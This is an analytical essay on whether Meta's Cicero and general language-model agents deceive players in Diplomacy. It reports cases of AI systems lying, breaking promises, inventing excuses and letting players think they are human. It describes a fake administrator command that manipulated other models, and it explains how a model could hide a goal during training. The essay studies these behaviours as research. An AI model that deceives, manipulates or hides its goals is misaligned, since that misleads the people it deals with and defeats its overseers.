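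None of these measurements captures alliances directly. The detector looks for particular moves and checks only the previous message for context, so it finds nothing when Turkey proposes a general alliance and Italy insincerely accepts. It would also miss trust that develops over several turns, which strong human players are supposed to be good at building.

### Does Cicero win by tactics more than by talk?

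Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero relies on strategy and hasn't mastered communication. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which tests general language models on Diplomacy, repeats this as established and suggests that specialised communication training may matter less than people thought.

Three results support this conclusion. Cicero did well in the 24 games even though people found it hard to plan with and its suggestions often failed to persuade them. In the earlier experiment with 180 games among copies of Cicero, sending sensible messages earned hardly more centres than sending random ones. Diplodocus had already finished top of a field of human players without sending any messages.

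But Diplodocus played in games where nobody could talk. In full-press Diplomacy, a player who stays silent while everyone else negotiates is at a disadvantage, as the silent agents in Meta's simulations were. The 180 games don't rule out that disadvantage, because they didn't compare real messages with silence.

Tactics and social skill are also hard to separate in Cicero. Its planner uses the conversation to predict whom it can rely on, and it uses a value function trained on the assumption that people will coordinate. Choosing the right neighbour to support is both a tactical decision and part of being a good ally, so a poor score for persuasion doesn't mean that Cicero was bad at making that choice.

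The evidence suggests that Cicero doesn't need to be especially persuasive to win, and that it probably gains more from good moves than from well-written messages. But no one has shown that it could do without messages when playing with people. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned five to ten more games in which Cicero could send humans only information about moves. Those games would help separate the value of arranging moves from the value of everything else Cicero writes, though with so few games, only a large drop in its winning rate would be detectable.

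## Honesty, changed plans and betrayal

Wongkamjan and colleagues flagged about as many broken commitments per game for Cicero as for people. This count doesn't show whether a player meant to keep a commitment when making it. A player who breaks a promise of peace has lied if they were already preparing to attack when they made it, but not if they gave up on it after the position changed. Most of the dispute over Cicero's honesty is about this difference.

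### Four ways to mislead an ally

Suppose France tells England that it will stay out of the English Channel, and a French fleet enters the Channel that turn. France may have told a lie or dropped a promise. It could also have misled England by withholding a plan or inventing a fact:

- A *lie* is a statement the speaker takes to be false, made so that someone else will believe it. France was already planning to enter the Channel when it wrote.
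- A *dropped promise* is one the speaker meant at the time. France planned to stay out, then found a better move.
- A *withheld plan* involves no false statement. France plans to enter the Channel and talks to England about something else.
- An *invented fact* is a claim with no information behind it. People who invent excuses are usually lying, but a language model may produce an excuse simply because people often write one in that situation.

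We can apply these definitions to Cicero without deciding whether it has beliefs, because it has a planned set of orders whenever it writes a message. A message about its moves that contradicts those orders looks like a lie, but it could be a mistake by the language model, so calling it a lie also requires some evidence that the falsehood served a purpose. If the message fits the orders but Cicero later submits different ones, Cicero has dropped a promise.

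A promise can become deceptive later if the person who made it drops it without saying so. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of two people who agree to share a flat before one gets a job in another town. Telling the other person immediately is very different from saying nothing for weeks while they still rely on the agreement.

*AI Deception*, the paper that made the main case against Cicero, defines deception more broadly, as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This applies whether or not the system has beliefs or goals of its own. The paper also holds that an honest commitment must be sincere when made and upheld afterwards, so by this standard every broken promise is a failure of honesty.

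### What Meta claimed

In the Cicero paper, Bakhtin and colleagues write that they reached human-level performance by controlling the dialogue so that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They also acknowledge that it sometimes contradicted its plans.

The team's public statements were stronger. MetaAI_Official wrote on Reddit that Cicero might change its mind about its moves but "does not intentionally lie". *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, saying that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" because its messages matched the actions it was currently planning. He added that it sometimes changed its mind. The commentary also quotes Meta's promotional video calling Cicero "fundamentally honest and fundamentally collaborative".

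Cicero writes its messages from the orders it intends to play at that moment, a choice that Bakhtin and colleagues say "maximizes Cicero's honesty". In their test of unfiltered messages, 117 out of 126 matched the plan. This supports calling Cicero "largely honest" if honesty means agreement with its current plan, but the test didn't measure whether Cicero kept its promises.

Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, went further in Vice's *Meta’s Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, saying that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie and that it had learned this just as the best human players do. But the dialogue model only imitated people, so it couldn't have learned that lying was a bad strategy. In simulated games, Cicero did about as well without the intents and filters that kept its messages in line with the plan. Goff may have been right about games with people, but the published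 results don't show it.

He also told Vice that Cicero learned not to volunteer information but would usually answer a direct question honestly. According to Goff, it performed better even when it openly told players it was attacking them. This is hard to reconcile with the value filter, which the team built to stop Cicero from revealing its plans to the players those plans would hurt.

### How Cicero can break its word without lying

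Cicero replans after every message and doesn't store promises as commitments. A promise affects the plan only through the text of the conversation, which makes the promised move more likely under the anchor policy.

This means Cicero will break a promise if the gain is large enough, and the gain needed is small. Even if keeping a promise is 45 times as likely as breaking it under the anchor, Cicero will break it for a gain of about 1.1 percentage points of final score. For Cicero to keep a promise when breaking it would gain five percentage points, keeping it would have to be 17 million times as likely as breaking it under the anchor.

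The value function doesn't penalize betrayal, because its input doesn't include messages. An attack on England therefore has the same estimated value whether France promised peace a minute earlier or never wrote to England. Cicero can allow for players' tendency to hit back when attacked, but not for England being angrier because of the broken promise.

Long-running agreements are especially fragile. Players often agree to keep a province empty as a demilitarized zone, which works only if both respect it for several turns, but Cicero's planner works out only the current turn's moves. Cicero might stay out for two years because its fleet is more useful elsewhere, repeating the promise each turn, and then enter in 1903 because the move is now worth two points more. Each message could still have matched its plan when Cicero sent it.

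Once a plan turns hostile, the value filter also works against giving a warning. In the earlier example of an attack on Munich, Cicero's candidate messages to Germany might include these three:

| Candidate message | Cicero's expected score if it attacks |
|---|---|
| "I'm going for Munich this turn." | 17% |
| "What do you think Russia is up to?" | 19% |
| "Munich is safe, I'm heading west." | 20% |

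The value filter would probably remove the honest warning. It would keep the false reassurance, because Germany is more likely to leave Munich undefended after reading it. Bakhtin and colleagues say the filter is meant to influence the partner's policy in ways that benefit Cicero, and the filter's calculation does not include whether a message is true.

Cicero relies on the intent-correspondence filter to catch the reassurance, but in tests this filter missed about a third of such contradictions. It may also miss them whenever the planned orders already seemed very unlikely. The researchers set it to reject a message if the predicted probability of those orders fell by more than 0.005. If this means a simple difference in probability, as their description suggests, the filter can't reject a message when the orders had a probability below 0.5% to begin with. A reassurance could lower the predicted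 probability of an attack from 0.4% to 0.1% and still pass. A victim would be most likely to call an attack a betrayal when the conversation had made it seem this unlikely.

The language model was also trained on few honest messages to enemies because, as Bakhtin and colleagues note, people rarely state their intentions truthfully in hostile situations. A hostile plan therefore sometimes gave the model an input unlike those in its training data. No part of Cicero is designed to lie, but when the language model produces a lie by mistake, the value filter may well rate it above a truthful message.

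### The charge of premeditated deception

*AI Deception* draws on the records of Cicero's games to report what it calls numerous examples of deception that Meta's paper had not reported. It accuses Cicero of premeditated deception, betrayal and "bald-faced lies", and gives an example or two of each.

#### The North Sea

In the most serious example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. It finished the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

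*AI Deception* argues that a change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero made the promise to England after it had planned the betrayal with Germany. That rules out a single change of plan, but Cicero could have changed its plan twice, first in favour of England and then back. Such quick reversals are possible whenever two plans have similar values. However, promising to help England would have shifted the anchor towards keeping that promise, so the advantage of attacking with Germany would have had to outweigh that shift.

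The other possibility is that Cicero was planning to work with Germany all along, and its message to England contradicted that plan. This would be the closest Cicero could come to lying. *AI Deception* doesn't report which orders Cicero was planning when it sent each message, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

*We need to talk about Cicero* accepts that Cicero could technically have changed its plan twice, but calls this an absurd way to think about deception. It argues for judging Cicero by whether its messages and moves look deceptive and harm another player. That is a reasonable way to assess how England was affected, but to know what kind of system Cicero was, we also need to know how it produced the messages.

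Cicero's last message to Germany included the remark "England thinks I'm supporting him". From a person, this would be close to confessing a deliberate deception. But Cicero could have written it even if it had not made its promise to England in order to mislead, because the dialogue model receives Cicero's conversations with all six players, and the promise was therefore part of its input when it wrote to Germany. Still, England was by then relying on a promise that Cicero no longer planned to keep, and Cicero told Germany about this instead of warning England, so it was at least withholding its plan from England.

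But "premeditated" goes too far. *AI Deception* says that Cicero planned in advance to build a fake alliance so that its victim would leave itself undefended. That would have required comparing different sequences of messages and working out where each would lead, but Cicero's planner compared sets of orders for the current turn. The value filter could compare single messages by their effect on England's next orders. It might therefore have favoured a reassuring message because England would then leave the sea open, but it couldn't have started the conversation for that purpose.

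#### Broken peace agreements

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, then soon suggested to Germany that they attack England together. This fits the pattern of a dropped promise. *AI Deception* cites it as evidence that Cicero "systematically betrayed its allies" once they were no longer useful, but gives no count of how many agreements Cicero kept. A few striking examples from thousands of messages can't establish how often it betrayed people.

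*We need to talk about Cicero* also objects to requiring that an honest commitment always be upheld, since people can justifiably withdraw from an agreement if they have good reasons and give fair notice. This objection does little to defend Cicero, which, as the commentary points out, didn't give notice.

In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human playing Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take some guaranteed gains in Turkey and then betray Austria. Cicero's planner predicts other players' attacks, so this may have been the real reason. But intents contain orders without the reasons for them, and Cicero had no record of its earlier calculations, so it made up the explanation, even if the explanation was true.

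#### The girlfriend

Emily Dinan, one of Cicero's developers, described one odd example. Cicero's infrastructure failed for ten minutes during a game. When Cicero came back, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

*AI Deception* calls this excuse a bald-faced lie that may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. The excuse was certainly false, but nothing in the planner represented the breakdown, a girlfriend or the need to pass as a person. The dialogue model was known to make up personal details, so the excuse is best described as an invented fact. People decided to let players believe that Cicero was human, and that decision made the excuse believable.

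### The replies

*AI Deception* appeared in the journal Patterns in May 2024. Courthouse News quoted Peter Park, one of its authors, as saying that Cicero had systematically deceived human players, contrary to Meta's claim. Meta's researchers could describe Cicero as honest because its messages usually matched its current plan, while its opponents could feel deceived because the plan kept changing. So neither of the explanations the article suggested, that Meta had lied or that Cicero had become dishonest on its own, has to be true.

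Meta told the New York Post that its researchers' models were "trained solely to play the game Diplomacy", according to a Futurism report reposted by Prophecy Update (2024). This is relevant to how much the behaviour matters outside the game, but it doesn't address whether Cicero misled people while playing.

*We need to talk about Cicero* accuses Meta of hiding ordinary game-playing deception behind the phrase "changes its mind", and *AI Deception* of treating flexibility as dishonesty. It also cites a LessWrong commenter who questions whether Cicero makes promises at all. On this view, when Cicero writes that it will keep Galicia demilitarized, it may simply be producing what strong players tend to write in that position. This is partly right. Intents connect Cicero's messages to its planned orders, so a promise to support a move this turn has a definite meaning, but they give much less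 backing to a promise to keep Galicia empty for years.

The commentary is less convincing when it says that Cicero "gamed" the requirement to be honest. Nobody trained the dialogue model to get around that requirement, and the planner was never required to keep old promises. The commentary also infers from Cicero's success that its mixture of honesty and deception must have been close to the best one for winning, but Cicero could have won through good tactics despite choosing poorly when to be honest. Goff drew the opposite lesson from the same system, that lying is a bad strategy. Cicero's games can't settle this because nobody varied its honesty while keeping the rest the same.

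### When breaking a promise has a price

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind ran a more controlled test of whether honesty is beneficial in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022). They built Diplomacy agents that negotiated through formal contracts instead of English. They started with no-press agents that had learned from human games and then improved through reinforcement learning, or training on the results of their own play. They then gave these agents two ways to make agreements about the next turn.

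Under the simpler negotiation protocol, two agents could agree to peace. Neither could then move into a province the other occupied, enter or hold the other's supply centres, or help anyone else do so. Under the other protocol, two agents could agree on an exact set of orders for both sides, but each agent could settle on only one such deal per turn. The agents simulated the next turn to find deals that would benefit both parties.

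When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as those that couldn't, or 1.56 times as often if they could agree only to peace. The researchers then introduced "deviators", which signed contracts but could break them. The more capable type assumed that its partner would keep the agreement and looked for the most profitable response. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

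Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Some agents refused to negotiate with a deviator for the rest of the game. Others, called Sanctioning Agents, actively punished it by choosing moves with the highest value of

own expected result − α × deviator's expected result, with α = 1

Suppose a Sanctioning Agent can choose between a move that gives it a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 25%, and one that gives it 17% and the deviator 15%. It would choose the first move before the betrayal but the second afterwards, giving up three percentage points of its own chance to reduce the deviator's by ten. When most of the players were Sanctioning Agents, deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents did.

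A smarter deviator might wait for a safer moment. The researchers built one, the Learned Deviator, that kept every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. They tuned both thresholds to win as often as possible against six Sanctioning Agents, using over 40,000 games for each setting. The best versions behaved as follows:

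| | Peace contracts | Contracts on exact moves |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Advantage in win rate over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of the betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a betrayal | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The Learned Deviator won often after a betrayal, but it waited to betray until its opponents were weak, so betrayal may not have caused all those wins. Over all games, its advantage was only 1.7%. If every game had a winner, that would mean winning about 14.5% of games instead of an equal share of 14.3%.

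The Learned Deviator optimized only for winning the current game, yet it kept almost all of its agreements because breaking them usually hurt its chances. It judged this by comparing its options with the contract it had signed. Cicero had no comparable way to calculate the effect of breaking an agreement, because its value function couldn't distinguish a betrayal from any other attack.

However, the agents' honesty was somewhat artificial, because the researchers built in the willingness to punish, and punishing others sets back the agent that does it. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was not completely stable, because an agent that went on learning could gain by punishing less or by breaking contracts itself. They suggest that playing repeatedly against the same opponents might strengthen the incentive to cooperate. Formal contracts also make every violation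 obvious, whereas players can dispute whether anyone broke a vague promise in English.

The Learned Deviator's late betrayals resemble those of human players, who sometimes keep their promises until a decisive moment near the end. Wanting a better result in the current game is enough to make such a betrayal worthwhile. Cicero could mislead its allies even more easily, since its planner only had to find a better move after the promise, and nothing obliged Cicero to tell them that its plan had changed.

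## Diplomacy played by a single general language model

Cicero uses separate parts for planning and writing, but a general language model such as GPT-4 can attempt both, reading a description of the board, negotiating in English and submitting orders. If a single model can play as well as Cicero, then playing at that level doesn't require separate parts.

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a study of bargaining, describes the same choice between using a language model as an interface to a separate strategic program, as some researchers do, and training a single model to decide the strategy itself, as the study does. Several groups have built single-model agents that can finish games of Diplomacy. One group reports a narrow lead over Cicero, but none of the groups reports games against people.

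### Describing the board in text

A general language model needs the board position described in text. *Democratizing Diplomacy* presents a harness (software that connects a model to the game) that lets language models play full-press Diplomacy without extra training.

The models play without training, but the harness helps them. For each unit, it lists the legal moves, the neighbouring regions, the nearest enemy units and the nearest supply centres to capture. For an Italian army in Venice, for example, it notes that an Austrian fleet is next door in Trieste. It also works out the shortest routes, taking into account that armies can't cross water on their own.

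The harness also has each model keep a private diary and label every other power on a five-point scale from enemy to ally. After negotiating, the model writes a summary of what it agreed to, what it intends to do and whether it will keep its agreements. These notes preserve its alliances between turns, whereas Cicero kept no explicit record of its allies.

The models were sensitive to how the harness presented the game. Orders from earlier turns tended to sway them, and more of their orders succeeded when the researchers left the earlier ones out. Repeating the possible moves in a short list also helped. Even so, the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of orders in the main benchmark.

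### Scores against a weak field

In the benchmark, the tested model always played France, and Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, played the other six powers. Each model played 20 games that ended by 1925, with three rounds of negotiation per turn. Its score was

years survived + supply centres + years left when it won (if it won)

The reported scores imply that years count from 1900, so a France that survives to 1925 with six centres scores 31.

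OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the twelve models in the preprint's table, at 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 at 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 39.5. Mistral-Small scored 31.1, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 came last with 29.4. The margins of error for the leaders are about three points, so their order means little. The scores have a correlation of 0.65 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers.

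These results show that general models can play the whole game and that some play much better than others, but not how the models compare with Cicero or with people. Beating six copies of a small model that often submits invalid orders doesn't require strong play.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* also tries to separate negotiation from tactics. In no-press games, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, but in full-press games it led by only 0.65. The researchers suggest that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. However, the full-press difference is so uncertain that a true lead of 3.1 points would also fit the data.

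### Telling the models to attack

Many models wasted turns by leaving their units where they were. Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time. The researchers rewrote the instructions in three increasingly aggressive versions, the last of which told models that their units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". Holds then fell to 24.1% of Mistral-Small's orders. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine of ten games with the most aggressive instructions, up from three of ten before.

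Every's *To Improve LLMs Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, an account of the same project, reports that aggressive prompting turned GPT-5 from "a patsy into a formidable contender". A model's cautious defaults may therefore partly explain a poor score in the harness. Cicero has less of this problem because its planner compares moves by expected score.

The researchers also used an emotion classifier to measure aggression in the models' messages. Aggression rose as games went on in Qwen3's messages, started high and levelled off in Kimi-K2's, and stayed low throughout in those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-Small.

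In one game described in the preprint of *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Italy with war unless Italy withdrew two armies. Italy, played by Devstral-Small, complied, and France invaded anyway. In another game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey against o3's Russia and gave up Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire, although it could have defended itself. Russia soon eliminated Turkey.

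The researchers see this as a sign that Kimi-K2 adapts to its opponent's strength. But France was strong in the first game and Turkey was in trouble in the second, so the positions alone might explain the difference.

Before eliminating Turkey, o3 promised that Turkey would be "not pestered in any future games" if it disbanded its last fleet. Kimi-K2, playing Turkey, accepted and passed on information about Italy. The benchmark games were independent, so o3 would have had no record of this promise in a later game. Like Cicero's apologies, the offer may imitate what people say when they expect to meet again.

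### Persuasion and broken promises

To study persuasion, the researchers replayed a single turn many times. All six other powers began the turn regarding Turkey as an enemy, and the researchers told the model playing Turkey to improve those relationships using one particular method. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played Turkey, with 20 trials per method, while Mistral-Small played the other powers. An attempt succeeded if another power changed its label for Turkey from "enemy" to anything friendlier.

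Appeals to reason, empathy and fairness had almost no effect. Lies, sincere apologies and a fake command worked better. The fake command was a message that posed as an administrator's instruction and told the recipient to obey. According to the preprint, lies succeeded 11% of the time and the fake command 31%.

Cicero's separate planner gave it some protection against such manipulation, as it did with the false thank-you. In the harness, the same model reads a manipulative message and decides what to do about it, and no separate calculation checks its decision. But the experiment measured labels rather than orders, so it isn't clear how many of these successful manipulations would have changed a move. Mistral-Small was the only target, and larger models may be harder to fool.

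The preprint also reports how often four models broke promises, based on eight games per model. One copy of GPT-4o found the promises in the models' messages, and another judged whether the models' next orders kept them.

| Type of promise | Share broken, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 10% to 30% |
| To defend or not attack | 19% to 49% |
| To join an attack | 60% to 78% |
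| To support another unit | 66% to 76% |

*Democratizing Diplomacy* interprets this pattern as an emerging understanding of strategic cost, because the models kept the promises that limited them least. But the models may have kept those promises because they were the easiest to carry out. A model that leaves its units where they are will keep most promises of neutrality without trying. To keep a promise of support, it has to write a valid order that exactly matches the other player's move, which these models often failed to do. The judge counted failure to act as a broken promise, so much of the apparent betrayal could be incompetence.

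The judges were also imperfect. When three versions of GPT-4o judged 50 messages, they agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. The rates above can't be compared with Cicero's roughly 1% of flagged messages, because they are shares of promises rather than of all messages.

### Do language models negotiate like people?

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* studies what negotiators write rather than how often they win. The Carnegie Mellon University researchers labelled messages with eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, giving personal thoughts, complimenting and reassuring. A message can contain several tactics.

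Crowd workers had earlier labelled such messages inconsistently, so three of the researchers labelled 128 messages themselves and tested how well small language models could reproduce their labels. Qwen3-8B did best when it had both written instructions and examples. The researchers then used it to label the messages in about 4,000 human games from webDiplomacy.

All eight tactics correlated with gaining supply centres in the same year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). Eventual winners also used more of these tactics than losers who held the same number of centres.

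These correlations are weak, since even the strongest one accounts for less than 6% of the variation in centres gained. They also don't show that the tactics caused the gains. Apologies had a correlation of 0.18, but players may apologise because they have just taken someone's supply centre. Players in strong positions may also have more people to talk to.

The researchers then had three language models reply to people's messages at 1,000 points in these games. The models used the tactics in different proportions from people, and all three offered reassurance and personal thoughts less often. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, was closest to human style. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 was furthest from it, especially in how it discussed moves and shared information.

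Further training on 18,420 human messages from successful turns brought all three models closer to human style, though they still differed from people in reassurance and personal thoughts. The models didn't play any games, so nobody knows whether the more human style would have won them more centres. The researchers also tested only small models, and larger ones might differ less from people.

### DipLLM and the 1.5% claim

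A general language model may be weaker at choosing moves in Diplomacy than at writing messages. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to choose orders in no-press games. They report that it outperforms Cicero with 1.5% as much data, but neither system negotiated in their tests.

They started from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The main difficulty is the number of possible order sets: three units with 26 options each already have 17,576 combinations. DipLLM therefore chooses an order for one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already chosen:

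π(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) = π(*a*₁) · π(*a*₂ | *a*₁) · … · π(*a*ₙ | *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁)

Here *a*₁ is the first unit's order, and the bar means "given". The model now makes three choices, each from 26 options, instead of one choice from 17,576.

Xu and colleagues created training examples by running piKL on positions from games played by DipNet, the bot that imitates human players. They also used DipNet as piKL's anchor policy. The language model learned to choose the orders piKL produced, with more weight on those that had higher estimated values. In effect, they used piKL's planning to train the model to play without planning each turn.

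Choosing orders one by one and training the model both improved its play. Against six copies of DipNet, the untrained model scored 0.2% when it chose all its orders at once and 9.9% when it chose them one by one. Training raised the second score to 29.4%. General reasoning ability did not make up for the lack of this training. In a mixed pool of players, DipLLM scored 60.7%, o3-mini 16.3%, DeepSeek-R1 14.6% and GPT-4o 3.7%.

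In a pool of five bots, DipLLM scored 23.0% and Cicero scored 20.8%. However, Xu and colleagues had switched off Cicero's search to save time, so Cicero's network chose moves without the planning it had used in its games with people.

The DipLLM paper reports that DipLLM also won more than one seventh of its games against six copies of Cicero that used search. But in the paper's appendix, DipLLM without search scored 16.7% against Cicero but won 13.1% of its games, slightly below one seventh. Its score rose to 20.2% when it used some search.

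The 1.5% figure is a rough estimate. Cicero's developers hadn't published how much game data they generated, so Xu and colleagues estimated it from the number of processors used. The figure also leaves out the human games behind DipNet and the huge amount of text used to train Llama 3.

### Richelieu's memory and its match with Cicero

Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Richelieu*, report a direct full-press match with Cicero. Their agent uses a general language model, usually GPT-4, without any further training. It goes through several steps each turn:

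1. It judges which powers are allies or enemies and what they want.
2. It sets sub-goals, such as containing a strong rival, and revises them in light of similar situations in its memory.
3. It negotiates, asking itself whether each player is lying and whether it needs to deceive them.
4. It chooses its orders.
5. It stores the position, messages, orders and sub-goals, and later rates how well the sub-goals worked out.

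Richelieu fills its memory by playing games against copies of itself. If it is playing France and considering an early attack on England, it looks up earlier positions in which it had a similar goal. If those attacks went badly, their low ratings count against trying again. The network's parameters never change, so all this learning is in the stored text.

Guan and colleagues tested two arrangements, one with four copies of Richelieu and three of Cicero, and one with the numbers reversed. The table gives averages per copy. "Came first" combines outright wins with draws in which the player held the most centres.

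| Arrangement | Richelieu won | Cicero won | Richelieu came first | Cicero came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Richelieu, three Cicero | 6.8% | 6.0% | 15.5% | 12.9% |
| Three Richelieu, four Cicero | 6.7% | 6.1% | 15.0% | 13.1% |

Guan and colleagues typically played 1,000 games per test. If they did so here, the difference in outright wins could easily be due to chance, but the difference in first places probably isn't. So Richelieu seems to have been at least as good as Cicero in this field.

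This is the best evidence that Cicero's design isn't necessary, but Cicero's developers built it to cooperate with people, and copies of Richelieu may have found it easier to work with each other than with Cicero. Human players might have preferred either agent, or neither.

Richelieu has one network but still divides the work into planning and talking, so the match also doesn't show that a general model can play well without any division of labour. Plain GPT-4, without Richelieu's extra steps, won only 0.4% of its games against Cicero. Guan and colleagues then added the steps one after another. Judging the other players raised the win rate to 0.7%, sub-goals to 3.3%, the negotiation steps to 3.8%, reflection on past experience to 5.2% and memories from self-play to 6.7%. The negotiation steps added less than the sub-goals or the memories, although the effects might have been different in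 another order.

### How the designs compare

| | Cicero | Untrained models in the harness | DipLLM | Richelieu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best evidence of strength | 25.8% against people | Wins against a small model | Outscored Cicero without search, no-press | Slightly ahead of Cicero, programs only |
| Human Diplomacy games used | Over 40,000 with messages | None | Indirectly, through DipNet | None |
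| Plan behind a message | A set of orders | Diary and stated intent | No messages | Written sub-goals |
| Kept between games | Nothing beyond training | Nothing beyond training | Nothing beyond training | Memories of earlier games |

The single-model designs need far fewer recorded Diplomacy games, but they still depend on human data. General models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which probably includes Diplomacy rulebooks and strategy articles because the game is so old.

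A general model's written plans are easier to understand than Cicero's intents, but they are less reliable evidence of what produced its messages. A diary can include reasons and mention deception, while Cicero's intents contain only orders. Kimi-K2, for instance, wrote in its diary that its army in Tuscany could threaten Italy and then move on to Rome. But Cicero's language model receives the intent before it writes a message, and researchers can change the intent to see how the message changes. A model in the harness writes its statement of intent after negotiating, so the statement may not reflect what produced its messages. Richelieu sets its sub-goals before it negotiates, but its messages could still depart from them.

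Richelieu is the only one of these agents that learns from one game to the next. Its memory mostly helps it judge positions and goals, since Guan and colleagues describe its ratings of other players' credibility as short-term. It also stores old messages, so it could look up how a player controlling Germany once deceived it. In self-play, however, that player was another copy of Richelieu.

There is little published evidence on newer models. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, a leaderboard, ranks Gemini 3 Pro first of 15 models with 60%, followed by o3 with 58% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 57%. It doesn't list the opponents or the number of games played, and it doesn't include Cicero. Cicero doesn't seem to have played a frontier model from 2026 in any published match, and nobody appears to have repeated Richelieu's match independently.

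A trial like Cicero's, with a general model among six people, would show whether such a model can win human cooperation. Researchers would also need to test the same language model with and without a separate planner to find out whether the planner matters. Richelieu's match can't show this, because GPT-4 is far more capable than the language model that wrote Cicero's messages.

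## What it means for a system's goals to end with the game

Richelieu stores memories of earlier games, while Cicero starts each game without any. Richelieu's goals may still last no longer than Cicero's, because a system can use old information purely to do well in the current game.

A system is *episode-bounded* if its objective gives no weight to anything after the current episode, which for Cicero is one game. For example, two futures might be identical until the game ends, with Cicero finishing on 12 supply centres, but in one of them the person playing England is so angry that they will never ally with it again. An episode-bounded system rates the two futures equally. Most human players would prefer the one without the angry opponent, at least if they expected to meet again.

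Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, call this property *myopia*. *Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) illustrates it with a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode but takes away 10 in the next. An agent that ignores later episodes presses the button every time, and from the second episode on it loses a net 9 points per episode.

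Whether a system's goals end with the game matters for safety because a goal that spans many episodes can give the system a reason to hide it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes an agent whose goal is to reach point B, although its training rewards it for reaching point A and will modify it if it goes to B. If the goal covers only the current episode, the agent goes straight to B and its developers see the problem. If the goal covers all episodes, the agent does better by going to A until training ends and to B from then on, because going to B during training would let it reach B only once. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) treats a goal that extends beyond the episode as a precondition for this kind of deception.

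### Four meanings of "short-term"

Calling a system short-term could refer to any of four things:

- *Scoring span*: over what period do results count towards its objective?
- *Planning horizon*: how far ahead does it look when it chooses an action?
- *Memory*: what information about the past can it use?
- *Reach*: how long do the effects of its actions last?

Whether a system is episode-bounded depends only on the period its objective scores, not on how far ahead it plans, what it remembers, or how long its effects last. A player who grabs a centre in spring and loses two in the fall plans only a short way ahead, but may badly want to win the game. A person with amnesia can still care about next year. A chess program's objective covers only the game, even if losing to it puts a child off chess for life.

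A system with a short planning horizon can still act with foresight if whatever judges its actions looks further ahead. Cicero's value function provides that foresight, while a person provides it in MONA, a training method that David Lindner of Google DeepMind explains in an interview with Filan (2025). The person judges whether each action is a good idea in general, and the system learns to choose actions that earn approval. It doesn't learn to pursue rewards several steps later, which is meant to stop it from discovering elaborate ways to cheat.

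### Cicero's answers

| Question | Cicero |
|---|---|
| Scoring span | One game, which ends after 1908 at the latest |
| Planning horizon | A search of the current turn, with a value function that estimates the score at the end of the game |
| Memory | Messages, positions and orders from the current game only |
| Reach | Effects on human opponents may outlast the game |

The period over which Cicero scores outcomes is unusually easy to check because its planner chooses moves by an explicit formula. According to Brown and colleagues, the formula's value function outputs seven numbers, one for each player's expected share of the final score, and has no output for anything after the game. The formula also pulls the planner's choices towards the anchor policy, and this pull doesn't depend on the moves' consequences.

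The dialogue model only imitates, so it has no objective about results either. Its predictions during training couldn't change how the recorded conversations continued, so training didn't reward it for steering them. Xu and Hubinger describe a similar ideal, an imitator that never imitates less accurately now to make its task easier later.

None of the inputs that Brown and colleagues list identifies the person playing each power, so Cicero couldn't recognise someone it had played before. Bakhtin and colleagues note that the league hid usernames during games, so other players couldn't easily recognise Cicero either.

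Cicero's planner did not account for effects on later games, but its behaviour in one game might still have lowered its score in another. Its 40 games had 240 seats for opponents, and 82 people filled them, so each person met Cicero about three times on average. If Cicero, playing anonymously as England, betrayed someone in August, that person may have trusted the next England less, and the next England could also have been Cicero.

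### Why many training games don't create a goal across games

Cicero's value function was trained on a vast number of self-play games, but for each position it learned to predict only the expected final score of that game. Averaging over many games made this estimate more accurate without extending it to later games. Training on many games therefore doesn't imply a goal of doing well across all of them.

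Relying on what developers call an episode can still lead to mistakes about when a system's goals end. Carlsmith distinguishes the *intuitive episode*, a natural unit such as a game of chess, from the *incentivized episode*, the period over which training actually pressures a system to care about results. The two can differ if actions in one unit affect rewards in the next.

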